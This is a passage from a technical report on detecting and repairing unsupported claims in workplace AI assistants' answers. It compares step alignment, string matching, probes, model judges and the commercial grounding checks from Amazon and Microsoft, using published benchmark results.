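2. Divide the procedure and the answer into steps with one action each. Attach every condition and warning to the step it governs.
3. Match each step in the answer with the source step that has the same action and object.
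4. Compare the values, conditions and order of the matched steps, then list everything on either side that has no match.

| Error | What the alignment shows | Would a claim-by-claim check catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Added step | A step in the answer has no match | Yes, unless another source passage contains it |
| Missing step | A required source step has no match | No |
| Wrong order | A step comes before one it depends on | No |
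| Dropped precondition | The source step has a condition that the answer lacks | Often not |
| Wrong value | Matched steps give different times, amounts or names | Usually |
| Merged procedures | The matches lead to two different procedures | No, if the source passages include both |

Errors can overlap in a single answer. Suppose an answer about the missing vibration readings tells the operator to check the cable and replace the sensor. Both instructions are in the manual, so a claim-by-claim check could pass them. But the answer merges two procedures and drops the condition that the sensor must be faulty, so the operator may replace a working sensor.

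The alignment requires someone to mark which steps are optional and which depend on earlier ones, because many company documents lack this information. The check also has to account for the question, because an employee stuck at step four does not need the first three steps again.

### The "Carry-over" button

In the leave example, an ordinary grounding check flags the invented "Carry-over" button but misses that the answer omits the written request to the HR service desk. The alignment shows that the button has no match in the source and the request has no match in the answer, which suggests that the button replaced the real step. Deleting the button would not be enough, because the employee still wouldn't know that she has to send a written request.

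Suppose the search also returned a guide to the portal, where a "Carry-over" button moves unspent training budget into the next year. The ordinary check would find the button in the source passages and might approve it. A rule like FixItFlow's might also approve it, because the answer copies the button's name exactly. The alignment would flag it, because the matching step belongs to the training-budget procedure and the question was about leave.

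### A swapped pair and a missing warning

Suppose an employee with a new phone asks the assistant how to move her sign-in codes to it. The IT department's procedure has six steps and a warning before step 5. The assistant gives all six steps but swaps steps 4 and 5 and leaves out the warning.

| Source procedure | Place in the answer | Claim-by-claim check | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Install the sign-in app on the new phone | 1 | Pass | Match |
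| 2. Open the security page on your laptop, using a code from the old phone | 2 | Pass | Match |
| 3. Choose "Add device" and scan the code on the screen with the new phone | 3 | Pass | Match |
| 4. Test the new phone by signing in with it | 5 | Pass | Flag: comes after step 5 |
| Warning: do not remove the old phone until the new one works | Absent | Nothing to check | Flag: missing warning |
| 5. Remove the old phone from your account | 4 | Pass | Flag: comes before the test |
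| 6. Erase the old phone and return it to the IT desk | 6 | Pass | Match |

The whole answer passes the claim-by-claim check. But it omits the warning to stop if the new phone doesn't work, so if it doesn't, the employee finds out only after removing the old phone, when she can no longer sign in.

The wording of the answer can affect the result. If it read "after removing the old phone, test the new one", a check that kept the sentence whole could compare the order of the steps with the source. With a numbered list, the order is lost as soon as the software splits the list into separate claims.

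Some changes of order are harmless, such as the employee opening the security page before installing the app. Sun and colleagues would penalize that swap too, because their rule allows actions to be omitted or repeated but not reordered. For company procedures, recording the actual dependencies is better, for example that step 5 requires step 4 to have succeeded.

### The missing benchmark

No public benchmark seems to check a workplace assistant's answers against the company's own procedures for invented or missing steps. In the closest benchmarks, a model has to find errors in a procedure without seeing the original version, so they mostly measure whether the model can recognize an implausible procedure.

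*StepBench* (Rahmani, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used 6,885 procedures from the how-to website wikiHow. One task replaced a step with one from another procedure on a similar topic. Gemini 3 Flash did best, finding the foreign step 71% of the time. When the model had to choose a missing step from four options, its best score was 78%. Putting shuffled steps back in order was harder. GPT-5.6 Sol restored the original order in 63% of procedures, but in only 33% of those with nine or more steps.

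These scores cannot show how a check would perform on real answers. Every procedure in the foreign-step task contained an error, so the task gives no false-positive rate. In the missing-step task, a marker showed the model where the gap was. Some step orders counted as wrong would also have worked in practice.

A study of laboratory protocols provides false-positive rates. In *BioPRM*, Shao, Ling and colleagues (2026) planted errors in some protocols, left others intact and trained a small model to find the faulty steps. They also tested seven general-purpose models, three of which are in the table.

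| Checker | Recall, steps | False-positive rate, steps | Recall, whole protocols | False-positive rate, whole protocols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 57% | 8% | 75% | 43% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 56% | 11% | 76% | 50% |
| Qwen3.8-flash-next | 51% | 3% | 51% | 10% |
| BioPRM | 70% | 2% | 80% | 9% |

GPT-6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 wrongly flagged nearly half of the sound protocols. The other general models raised fewer false alarms but missed more of the faulty protocols. BioPRM caught more errors than any of them and raised few false alarms, but it was trained on the same kinds of errors that appeared in the test. A check with access to the source procedure should have an easier task because it can compare the steps directly, but how much easier is unknown.

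A company could build its own test by planting errors in its procedures. It could follow the example of Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), who used 2,000 altered laboratory protocols in *LabCompiler*, divided equally among four kinds of error. They replaced a value or material, deleted a critical step, made two distant steps inconsistent, or replaced a precise instruction with a vague one, such as "an appropriate amount". The company would also have to plant invented steps, swapped steps and merged procedures.

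It would also need people to agree on the labels. Chang and colleagues asked three people to look for errors serious enough to make a procedure fail. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.59 on whether a procedure contained such an error and 0.31 on where the first one was. Agreement should be higher when there is one official procedure to compare with. Chang and colleagues' benchmark left out procedures that use on-screen controls, so it contains nothing like the "Carry-over" button.

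### When the steps have to change

One objection to exact copying is that it makes answers rigid. An employee may have a Mac when the guide covers Windows, or may lack permission for one of the steps. A copied command can also be dangerous. If it contains the name of the server that failed last time, FixItFlow's rule would preserve that name, and an engineer in a hurry might restart the wrong machine.

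People often adapt procedures, even carefully tested ones. The 149 tasks in *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026) come from changes that scientists made to published laboratory protocols during real experiments. An assistant that could only copy written procedures would leave all such changes to the reader.

It would also be no help when no procedure exists. When Rossi and colleagues removed the correct procedures from the manuals but kept the symptoms, the assistant still gave every necessary step for 9 of the 25 best-worded questions and some of the steps for 3 more. The other 13 answers were wrong. An experienced engineer might still use such answers as a source of ideas, but most employees could not tell the good answers from the bad ones.

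Amazon tested a more flexible design on 100 Windows computers over ten weeks. *VIGIL* (Ahuja, Kordjazi and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that inspects the employee's computer, retrieves support articles and past cases, and writes a plan for that computer. A separate program checks each command against a set of rules. It allows low-risk commands, asks the employee to approve moderate-risk ones and blocks dangerous ones.

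This limits the damage from an invented step but does not detect it, because a permitted command may still not belong in the procedure. The pilot did not count invented steps either. A language model rated the quality of the answers at a median of 8 out of 10.

A compromise is to copy the fixed parts of a step and mark the parts that may change. A restart command could have a slot for the server's name, which the software fills from the current incident. The check would then confirm that the name belongs to the affected server and require an exact match for the rest of the command. The leave procedure could have a slot for the employee's country, with a list showing the right service desk for each country.

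Slots cannot cover every situation. If the assistant has to change a step in some other way, it should label the change and show the original wording beside it. For steps that can delete data or lock someone out, showing only the original is safer, as is referring the employee to the team responsible for the procedure if the original doesn't fit.

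## How well detectors find unsupported claims: string matching, probes and model judges

A detector can look up whether a document exists in a register and check an answer's steps against the written procedure. For most other sentences, it has to judge whether source passages written in ordinary prose support them. Several methods have been tested on the same public benchmark, RAGTruth, so their results are fairly easy to compare. On free text, matching words and numbers does little better than guessing. Model judges do much better, and small models trained for the task sometimes beat them. None of the published results is good enough for an assistant whose answers are nearly always sound.

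### What RAGTruth contains

Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAGTruth*, collected 17,790 responses that six language models wrote from supplied text. The models had three tasks:

- answering everyday questions from three web passages
- describing a restaurant or bar from its Yelp record and a few customer reviews
- summarizing a news article.

Two people read each response independently and marked the exact words that the source contradicted or did not contain. A third person reviewed the response if their marks differed considerably. The first two agreed 91.8% of the time on whether a response contained an error, but only 78.8% of the time on where it was. They marked additions even when they were probably true, such as a statement that a restaurant takes credit cards when its record does not mention payment. Additions, like Cursor's error, were much more common than contradictions, like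 Air Canada's, especially in question answering.

One response advised having a 3D ultrasound between weeks 20 and 32 of pregnancy "for the best pictures". The source recommends those weeks for the scan but says the best pictures come between weeks 24 and 30.

The test portion has 2,700 responses, six for each of 450 inputs. Mulakkayala and colleagues used the same responses in their experiment on repairing answers. About 35% contain at least one marked error, but *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) reports rates of 64.3% for the Yelp descriptions and 17.8% for question answering. By model, the rate ranges from 9.3% for GPT-4 to 55.8% for Mistral 7B.

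All six models in RAGTruth date from 2023, and a company would not choose any of them today. The passages are also short, averaging 243 words in question answering, while a workplace assistant may receive several pages of policy. RAGTruth is therefore better for comparing detectors than for predicting how many errors one would catch inside a company.

### Four kinds of detector

**String matching** takes the names, dates and numbers in an answer and searches for them in the source. Răduță and colleagues give the example of an invoice total of €1,234.56. The software adds up four weighted signals:

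| Signal | Weight | Correct total | Two digits swapped (€1,243.56) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact figure is in the source | 0.30 | Yes | No |
| It stands next to a label such as "Total Due" | 0.40 | Yes | No |
| It has the format of an amount of money | 0.15 | Yes | Yes |
| It is within a plausible range | 0.15 | Yes | Yes |
| **Score** | | **1.00** | **0.30** |

String matching is fast and needs no language model. But it would probably miss the ultrasound error, because the source contains both 20 and 32, and ordinary prose has no labels showing what each number refers to. It can also flag a correct paraphrase, such as "the end of November" for "30 November".

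Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, compare meanings as well as strings. They also repeat the match after removing the best piece of evidence or stripping out punctuation, since an accidental match is more likely to disappear. Their published results are for a language model trained on these scores, so they do not show how well the matching works by itself.

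**Trained classifiers** mark the unsupported words in an answer. *LettuceDetect* (2025) feeds the source, the question and the answer into a small language model, which estimates the probability that each word or part of a word in the answer is unsupported. The software joins neighbouring pieces that score above 0.5 into one highlighted phrase. The model was trained on RAGTruth responses in which people had marked the unsupported words. In the ultrasound answer, it should highlight the range of weeks, which would show a reviewer where to look.

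**Probes** use the internal states of a language model, the long lists of numbers that it computes as it processes text. The version by Rathmayr and colleagues works as follows:

1. A second model, the "observer", processes the source, the question and the finished answer. It writes nothing.
2. The software takes the numbers from a layer near the middle of the observer, keeps only those for the answer, and averages them.
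3. It compresses the average to 512 numbers. A simple formula, logistic regression, weighs them and returns the probability that the answer is unsupported.

The probe's weights come from 15,090 labelled responses. Because the observer is separate from the assistant, a company can use a probe even if its assistant runs on a closed commercial model. This probe gives one score for the whole answer and does not show where any errors are.

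**Model judges** are language models prompted to detect unsupported claims. They can give reasons for their judgments and need no labelled examples, although a company can also train one on examples.

Some detectors instead measure how uncertain the model was while writing. *SIRIN* (Parchiev, Filimonov and colleagues, 2026) compared several of these on questions about short texts. The best combination reached an AUROC of 0.69, where 0.5 is guessing, compared with 0.85 for GPT-5.4-mini as a judge. The assistant's stated confidence is not a dependable substitute either. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), which compared 16 detectors on 17 datasets, found that its value varied strongly with the task and the model.

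### String matching and judges in the HALO test

FlowX.AI sells software for building company assistants, and HALO is its six-layer design for containing their errors. The layers are answers from approved documents, fixed workflows, verification, abstention, a full log and continuous monitoring. The paper illustrates the design with an invented insurance company. Its only real measurements come from RAGTruth, on which Răduță and colleagues tested a simplified version of the string matching and two model judges.

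| Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Exact matches only | 0.627 |
| Exact and approximate matches plus arithmetic checks | 0.640 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge | 0.846 |
| GPT-5.4-mini as judge | 0.843 |
| Average of string matching and Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.841 |
| Average of string matching and GPT-5.4-mini | 0.837 |

At the threshold that worked best on the training responses, string matching caught 84% of the unsupported responses. Its precision was 41.5%, which implies that it also flagged about 64% of the sound ones. In question answering, it caught 91% of the unsupported answers with a precision of 20.7%, which means roughly 705 flags on 900 answers, of which 146 were correct. Flagging every answer would have given a precision of 17.8%.

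On the Yelp descriptions, the method had an F1 score of 0.776, slightly below the 0.783 it would have scored by flagging every description, because so many of them contain errors. It flagged about 94% of all the descriptions. Răduță and colleagues nevertheless call the method a strong signal for this dataset.

Rathmayr and colleagues found that ranking the same 2,700 responses by length alone gives an AUROC of 0.664, slightly above string matching. The gap is wider in question answering, where length reaches 0.712 and string matching 0.569. Length is a poor basis for a flag because a warning that an answer is long doesn't help an employee, but a check with access to the source should be able to outperform it.

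FlowX.AI's commercial software is more elaborate than the version tested. String matching is still useful for claims with a fixed form, such as a document number, an amount or a server name, but it is not a general test of whether prose supports a claim.

The paper also simulated abstention. When the system withheld the half of the responses with the lowest string-matching scores, the share of sound responses rose from 65.1% overall to 76.0% among those remaining. However, 324 of the 1,350 remaining responses were still unsupported, and 731 sound responses had been withheld. Withholding a fifth raised the share only to 67.4%. A model judge's scores would presumably do better, but the paper does not report that simulation.

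### Probing a model and asking it

Rathmayr and colleagues compared direct questioning with probes on the same responses, using four open models with between 3 and 14 billion parameters. When asked whether any part of a response lacked support, the models scored between 0.418 and 0.728. Probes of these models scored between 0.879 and 0.894, and each model's probe outscored its direct answers by at least 0.166.

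The gap is partly due to the prompt, which the researchers did not adjust for each model. One model scored 0.418, worse than guessing, which suggests that the prompt did not suit it. Still, *FlashAttention with Statistics* (Volodichev, Savichev and colleagues, 2026) tested different models and also found that probing beat asking, in all 12 combinations of four Qwen3 model sizes and three benchmarks.

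The size of the observer makes little difference to detection. *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers* (2026) tested seven models, the largest 18 times the size of the smallest, and their best results ranged only from 0.814 to 0.837. A small observer also keeps the check fast. The probes by Rathmayr and colleagues took 60 to 198 milliseconds per response on a data-centre processor.

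The probes were trained on 15,090 labelled examples, while the judges were given only a prompt, so comparing them doesn't show that a model's internal states contain knowledge that its answers leave out. Parchiev and colleagues provide a fairer comparison because they also trained a judge. The table shows their AUROC results for each of RAGTruth's tasks.

| Detector | Question answering | Summaries | Yelp descriptions |
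|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, asked outright | 0.761 | 0.642 | 0.790 |
| Qwen3-4B, best probe for each task | 0.880 | 0.828 | 0.853 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained as a judge | 0.935 | 0.918 | 0.934 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, asked outright | 0.888 | 0.820 | 0.868 |

Once the judge was also trained on labelled examples, it beat the probe on every task. Much of the probe's advantage in the other studies therefore probably came from the labelled examples. A probe still takes less computation to build, because training it only fits one formula and leaves the language model unchanged.

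GPT-5.4-mini roughly matched the probes without any training. Judges have improved a lot since Niu and colleagues tested GPT-4 Turbo. It caught 98% of the unsupported responses, but only 47% of the responses it flagged were actually unsupported. GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 are small, inexpensive models, so the best judges available in late 2026 would probably score higher.

### Unfamiliar documents and natural errors

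RAGTruth's training and test data share the same kinds of text and labelling rules, so a detector trained on RAGTruth may do worse on other data. *RAGognizer* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.92 for LettuceDetect on RAGTruth, but 0.61, 0.66 and 0.77 on three other question sets. The probes by Rathmayr and colleagues also transferred unevenly to HaluEval, another benchmark, reaching between 0.837 and 0.943 in question answering but at most 0.704 on summaries. A company that wants a trained detector should therefore expect to label some of its own assistant's answers.

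A detector's score also depends on where the errors came from. To build HaluEval, researchers instructed a model to write false answers. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier that reached an F1 score of 99.6% on those answers. It scored between 66% and 69% on two benchmarks, including RAGTruth, of errors that models had made without being told to.

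Volodichev and colleagues found a related problem in the benchmark HaluBench. A simple classifier based on word frequencies reached an AUROC of 0.84 after seeing only the answers, not the sources, so it must have picked up on differences in wording between the true and false answers. A vendor's score on such a benchmark may measure the same differences, and a buyer should ask how the false answers were produced.

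Current model judges also make mistakes on harder documents. In *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026), GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning checked whether court opinions supported the propositions that legal texts cited them for. It caught 60% of the planted errors in one collection and 82% in another, and wrongly flagged 13% and 14% of the valid citations. Recall could be lower on errors that occur naturally.

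### From AUROC to false alarms

The table gives rough estimates of how many warnings a company's employees would see, which can't be calculated from AUROC alone. The estimates assume that the scores of sound and unsupported answers form two bell curves of equal width, and that 5% of answers are unsupported. Each detector's threshold is set to catch 80% of the unsupported answers, so each correctly flags 40 of every 1,000 answers.

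| Detector | AUROC | False-positive rate | False flags per 1,000 answers | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| String matching | 0.640 | 63% | 599 | 6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge | 0.846 | 27% | 260 | 13% |
| Best probe | 0.894 | 18% | 169 | 19% |
| Best probe averaged with LettuceDetect | 0.924 | 12% | 112 | 26% |

Real scores do not follow bell curves exactly. For string matching at 84% recall, the method predicts a false-positive rate of 69%, while the test result implies 64%, so the estimates are reasonable but not precise.

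By the same conversion, a detector would need an AUROC of nearly 0.99 to reach a false-positive rate of about 1%, at which four out of five flags would be correct.

The table probably overstates how well the detectors work, because its AUROC figures pool easy and hard cases. A detector can score well partly by telling responses from Mistral, which made many errors, apart from responses from GPT-4, which made few. For the combination in the last row, averaging the AUROCs for each of the six models gives 0.896 instead of 0.924. On responses from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, about 10% of which contain errors, the best probe's F1 score at its normal threshold fell from 0.76 to 0.40. The error rate of a company's assistant is likely to be closer to those two models' than to the others', so the company needs to set the threshold using its own assistant's answers.

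### Multiplying the misses

In HALO, Răduță and colleagues argue for using several layers of detection. They argue that one detector always misses some errors, but that the share of errors escaping a layered system is the product of the shares each layer misses.

For two checks, the share of unsupported answers that escape both is:

share missed by the first × share of those that the second also misses

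If two checks each miss 20% of unsupported claims and their misses are independent, 4% of the claims will get past both (0.20 × 0.20). But some claims are hard for both checks to catch. If the second check misses 75% of the claims the first missed, 15% will get past both (0.20 × 0.75). The second check then catches only a quarter of the claims the first missed, even though it catches 80% of unsupported claims overall.

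If 50 of 1,000 answers are unsupported, one check misses 10 of them. A second check reduces the misses to 2 if the two checks' errors are independent, and to 7 or 8 in the correlated case. The second check also adds false alarms if a flag from either check is enough to stop an answer. If each check wrongly flags 10% of the 950 sound answers, independently of the other, together they flag 19%, or about 180 answers instead of 95.

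The HALO test measures how well each signal ranks the responses, but not how many unsupported responses both signals missed. Răduță and colleagues suggest that a real system could withhold a response if either signal falls below its own threshold. At the threshold in their test, string matching alone flags 64% of the sound responses, so this rule would flag at least that many.

They also take the two judges' nearly identical scores, 0.846 and 0.843, as a sign that the result does not depend on one model's peculiarities. That is fair for ranking quality, but the similar scores do not show that the judges complement each other, because both could have made the same mistakes.

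### Why a judge can repeat the writer's mistake

Language models learn from much of the same text, so they pick up similar expectations. A model judge may therefore accept the manager's approval in the leave example for the same reason the assistant added it.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, as did more accurate models, even from different companies. When one model graded another, it accepted wrong answers that matched its own mistakes, so it overrated models weaker than itself.

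The grading model in that experiment relied on its own knowledge, whereas a judge in a grounding check also has the source passage, which should reduce the overlap. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested a task closer to a grounding check. Nine models from seven families read pairs of short texts and decided whether one supported the other, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label was the majority view of 100 people.

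All nine models were wrong on the same 51 of 1,000 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When all nine agreed, they were right only 91% of the time. A majority vote was correct on 72.0% of the pairs, about the same as the best single model's 71.8%.

Kohli converts the overlap into a number of independent votes:

independent votes = number of judges / (1 + (number of judges − 1) × average correlation)

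The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, so nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent judges. Adding more would barely help, because at this correlation any number of judges is equivalent to at most 2.6 independent ones.

If two judges each miss 20% of errors and are correlated to the same degree, roughly 10% of errors would escape both, compared with 4% if the judges were independent. The figure would be about 7% for the least correlated pair of judges in the study and about 14% for the most correlated, so the 15% in the example above is slightly worse than the estimate for any pair Kohli tested. These estimates assume that the judges' misses overlap as much as their errors in general. The study also included many ambiguous items on which people disagreed, and the models may have shared a defensible minority reading. But differences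 in difficulty, as measured by that disagreement, explained only about 7% of the panel's shortfall.

### When a second check helps

Rathmayr and colleagues did gain from averaging two scores. LettuceDetect alone reached an AUROC of 0.864 and their best probe reached 0.894, while averaging the two detectors' scores gave 0.924. Averaging failed in the HALO test largely because string matching was much weaker than the judges and mostly added noise. Averaging did slightly improve average precision in that test, a measure that gives more weight to the responses with the highest risk scores.

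The probe and LettuceDetect were closer in quality and had different weaknesses. LettuceDetect scored 0.746 on summaries, against 0.838 for the probe, but was slightly ahead on the Yelp descriptions, at 0.897 against 0.880. The researchers chose the best of eight pairings on the test responses themselves, which they estimate inflated the AUROC by only about 0.002. But both detectors were trained on RAGTruth, so the gain from pairing could be smaller on a company's documents.

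A second check is most likely to help if it uses information the first did not, such as the document register or the steps of a stored procedure. A second model judge from another company may also help, but less than a buyer might expect from paying for it separately.

A company can measure the benefit of adding a second check by running both checks on the same labelled answers. Suppose the first misses 40 of 200 unsupported answers. If the second catches 32 of those 40, the checks are independent and 4% of the unsupported answers go undetected. If it catches only 10, 15% go undetected, and the second check may not be worth its extra false alarms.

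## Blocking, deleting or rewriting a flagged answer

Once a check flags an answer, the assistant can withhold it, show it with a warning, or change it before showing it. Amazon and Microsoft both sell grounding checks that leave much of this choice to the customer. In an experiment at Leiden University, deleting doubtful claims left fewer apparent errors than rewriting them. But when an answer covers a company's policies or procedures, deleting a claim can do more harm than leaving the error in.

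### What Amazon and Microsoft sell

Amazon's platform for AI models, Bedrock, offers a "contextual grounding check", separate from its Automated Reasoning checks. AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses* explains that the customer's software sends the service the source passages, the question and the answer. The service scores the answer for grounding (how well the source supports it) and relevance (how well it addresses the question). The customer sets a minimum for each score. If an answer scores too low, the service either replaces it with a preset message or only reports the result.

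AWS's *Guardrails for Amazon Bedrock can now detect hallucinations* (2024) demonstrates the check on a list of bank fees. The list includes a 23.99% charge for late credit card payments but no transaction charge for credit cards. When a customer asked about the transaction charge, the model's answer scored below the minimum grounding score of 0.85, so the service blocked it. The service was right to flag the answer, but the customer got a preset message instead of the useful reply, which was that the list contains no such charge.

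Microsoft's *Groundedness detection* describes a similar service with a fast mode, which gives only a verdict, and a slower mode, which explains which parts lack support. Microsoft recommends the fast mode for live assistants and the slower one for development. An optional correction feature, still in preview, rewrites unsupported text to match the source. Microsoft's input limits below come from its *What is Azure AI Content Safety?*, which lists the whole detection service as a preview.

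| | Amazon | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Supported uses | Summaries, paraphrases, answers to questions; conversation in the Standard tier only | Summaries and answers to questions |
| Source passages | Up to 100,000 characters | Up to 55,000 characters |
| Question | Up to 1,000 characters | At least three words |
| Answer | Up to 5,000 characters | Up to 7,500 characters |
| Languages | English, French and Spanish in the Classic tier; a separate list for Standard | English |
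| After a flag | Block or report | Report, with an optional correction |

Amazon's default Classic tier lowers the score for anything the source does not state, including reasonable inferences and conversational phrases. A friendly opening line could therefore help get a sound answer blocked. The Standard tier tolerates such phrases, but the tiers can score the same answer differently, so AWS tells customers to retest their minimum scores when they switch tiers.

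Amazon's service also combines all the source passages before it checks the answer, so it can miss claims that cite the wrong source unless the customer's software sends each claim separately, with only the section it cites.

Microsoft's correction examples are mostly simple swaps, such as changing a patient's name from Kevin to Jane, but one shows how a correction can mislead. The question is "What is the current interest rate?", the original answer gives 5%, and the source gives 4.5% "as of July 2024". The corrected answer gives 4.5% without the date, so it presents an old rate as the current one.

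A wrong value is also easier to correct than an unsupported claim. Microsoft has described its detector as a language model trained to judge whether a source supports a claim, refutes it or is neutral about it. A source that refutes a claim usually contains the right value, but if the source is neutral, as it probably was about Cursor's one-device rule, it contains nothing to replace the claim with. Microsoft says the corrected version may then omit the claim.

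### When the answer appears before the verdict

Many assistants stream their answers, displaying the text while the model is still writing. A check must then either delay the text or run after some of it has been displayed.

AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes two ways to scan a streamed answer. By default, the service holds each piece of text until it has scanned it, which adds some delay. In the alternative mode, it releases the text immediately and scans it in the background. If it finds a problem, it blocks the rest of the answer, but the user has already seen the beginning. Relevance is harder to judge partway through, and AWS warns that an irrelevant streamed answer can reach the user in full before the service flags it.

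Microsoft's *Content streaming* describes the same choice. In the background mode, the warning signal arrives within about 1,000 characters of the offending text. The leave answer from the first section is under 200 characters, so an employee could read it and close the window before the signal came. Microsoft suggests this mode for products such as internal development tools, provided the application can remove text it has already displayed. But an employee who follows each instruction as it appears may have already removed her old phone from her account by the time the application deletes the procedure.

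Holding back text about policies and procedures until it has been checked is worth the delay. The customer's software also has to detect when no check took place. If the filter built into Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service is down or too slow, the answer goes out unfiltered, with an error message in the accompanying data, according to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*. The filter checks grounding only for streamed answers and only in four regions.

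A check can also fail without any error message. J C (2025) reported on Microsoft's support forum, in *Groundedness Detection Character Limit Documentation/API Discrepancy*, that the detector correctly flagged a text of 750 characters but returned "false", meaning no problem found, once the text reached 751, although the stated limit was 7,500. Microsoft's staff confirmed the bug in April 2025 without giving a date for a fix. It affected a preview version from 2024, and Microsoft may have fixed it since. A company can test for such failures by regularly sending the check known bad answers of different lengths.

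### Accuracy claims and rival tests

In 2024, AWS advertised that its safeguards filter "over 75%" of hallucinated responses when a model answers from documents or summarizes them. This is a claim about recall, and the announcement gives no false-positive rate. Customers can raise recall as far as they like by raising the minimum score, but doing so also blocks more sound answers. Microsoft advertises that its service will "identify and correct generative AI hallucinations".

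No neutral test of either service seems to be available. Two companies that sell their own products have published tests, and both reported poor results.

Blue Guardrails' *Hallucination Detection Comparison* tested tools on 483 answers that seven language models had written to healthcare professionals' questions about medicines, in which people had marked the unsupported text. Amazon's check did best of the six outside tools, classifying 62.3% of the answers correctly. A tool that never flagged anything would have been right about 55% of the time, because about 45% of the answers contained an error. Microsoft's detector, Google's and the open-source tool MiniCheck were poor at locating the unsupported claims, with F1 scores between 22% and 24%. Blue Guardrails' own product classified 94.4% of the answers correctly, on a benchmark the company chose.

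Blue Guardrails could run Microsoft's detector on only 294 of the 483 answers, because the source passages for the other 189 exceeded 55,000 characters. Those were long regulatory documents, but an assistant that retrieves whole manuals could hit the same limit.

Shelf, which sells knowledge-management software, tested Microsoft's service in *Exposing the Limitations of Azure Groundedness Service in Detecting Hallucinations*. It took 1,000 questions with correct answers and swapped 250 of the answers so that they no longer matched their questions. The service flagged 88 of the 250 mismatched answers and 33 of the 750 untouched ones, for a recall of 35.2%, a false-positive rate of 4.4% and a precision of 72.7%. If only 5% of answers were wrong, precision would fall to about 30%. However, an answer taken from another question is not much like a plausible invented rule, and the test is undated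 and may describe an old version of the service.

These results are a reason for a company to test a service on its own documents before letting it block or rewrite anything, but they are too weak to rank the two services.

### Three repairs for the same claim

Mulakkayala and colleagues, at Leiden University, compared repairs on the 916 RAGTruth answers that their detector had flagged. The software worked in four steps:

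1. A rule-based program split the answers into 7,926 claims, or about nine per answer.
2. A language model, Qwen-2.5-32B, estimated the probability that the source supported each claim.
3. The 3,014 claims with a probability below 50% went to repair.
4. The software produced three versions of every answer. One deleted the doubtful claims. Another replaced each with the most similar fragment of the source. In the last, a smaller model rewrote them.

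Before accepting a replacement or a rewrite, the software checked it for numbers, dates and names that were missing from the source, and checked again that the source supported it. If a rewrite failed, the software tried the source fragment instead. If that failed too, it deleted the claim.

The earlier news example, in which the source confirmed the prison term but not the arrest date, shows the difference.

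| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Original | She was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison. |
| Deletion | Nothing |
| Source text | She could be sentenced to 15 years in prison. |
| Rewriting | She could face 15 years in prison. |

Deletion removed the true half of the claim as well, while the other two repairs kept it.

Replacing an unsupported claim with source text can also go wrong. One restaurant description praised the "classy and casual" ambiance without support, and the software replaced that claim with a sentence from a review complaining that the menu was "too scattered and overwhelming". The new sentence was faithful to the source but did not describe the ambiance.

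### How much survived, and how much of it was wrong

Three model judges then checked every version for unsupported text. The table shows how many percentage points each repair took off the share of answers that a judge rated faulty.

| Repair | Claims kept | Reduction, Qwen | Reduction, Llama | Reduction, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 62.0% | 39 | 26 | 4 |
| Source text | 71.6% | 32 | 22 | 3 |
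| Rewriting | 79.3% | 28 | 21 | 2 |

Deletion kept 64.3% of the text and rewriting kept 80.1%. All the judges ranked the repairs in the same order, although the gap between source text and rewriting under Llama could be due to chance.

The sizes of the reductions are much less reliable. Before any repair, Qwen flagged as faulty 74% of the answers that annotators had marked clean, Llama flagged 78%, and Gemma flagged 98%. Because Gemma flagged nearly every answer, it could record almost no improvement. Qwen recorded the largest improvement, but it had also chosen which claims to repair, so it was partly evaluating its own decisions.

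The third method is called rewriting, but it deleted more than half of the doubtful claims, even though it kept more than the other methods did. Of the 3,014 doubtful claims, the software accepted rewrites for 913 and source fragments for 459, and deleted the other 1,642. The model that did the rewriting was small and dates from 2024, so a current one would probably produce more rewrites that the software accepts.

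The claim checker was the larger problem. Mulakkayala and colleagues could compare its verdicts on 6,921 claims with the annotators' marks. It flagged 2,584 of those claims, but only 1,035 overlapped with text the annotators had marked as unsupported. Its precision was therefore 0.401, at a recall of 0.858, and the annotators had accepted three in five of the claims it flagged. Flagging only claims with a probability below 10% raised precision slightly, to 0.464, and lowered recall to 0.789.

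The software edited 83.5% of the 176 clean answers that the detector had wrongly flagged. Deletion removed an average of 2.7 claims from each clean answer it edited. So many answers were edited because each contained several claims, and the checker wrongly flagged about 27% of acceptable claims. If these mistakes were independent, an answer with nine acceptable claims would have a 94% chance of losing at least one. The annotators may have missed some errors in the clean answers, so a few of these edits could have been improvements.

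Question answering, the task closest to a workplace assistant's, had the highest share of claims sent to repair, at 49.6% compared with 34.3% for summaries. The researchers used the same cut-off for all tasks, but a company would do better to set one for each kind of answer.

### Why saying less scores better

The judges called an answer faulty if they found at least one unsupported passage. Deleting a claim can remove the only passage they objected to, and it rarely creates a new objection. Deletion therefore tends to raise the score even if the software deletes the wrong claims.

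Suppose an answer has nine claims, and the judge objects to each with a probability of 10%, independently of the others. The answer passes if the judge objects to none:

- with all nine claims, it passes 39% of the time (0.9⁹)
- after the software deletes five claims at random, it passes 66% of the time (0.9⁴)
- after the software deletes everything, it always passes.

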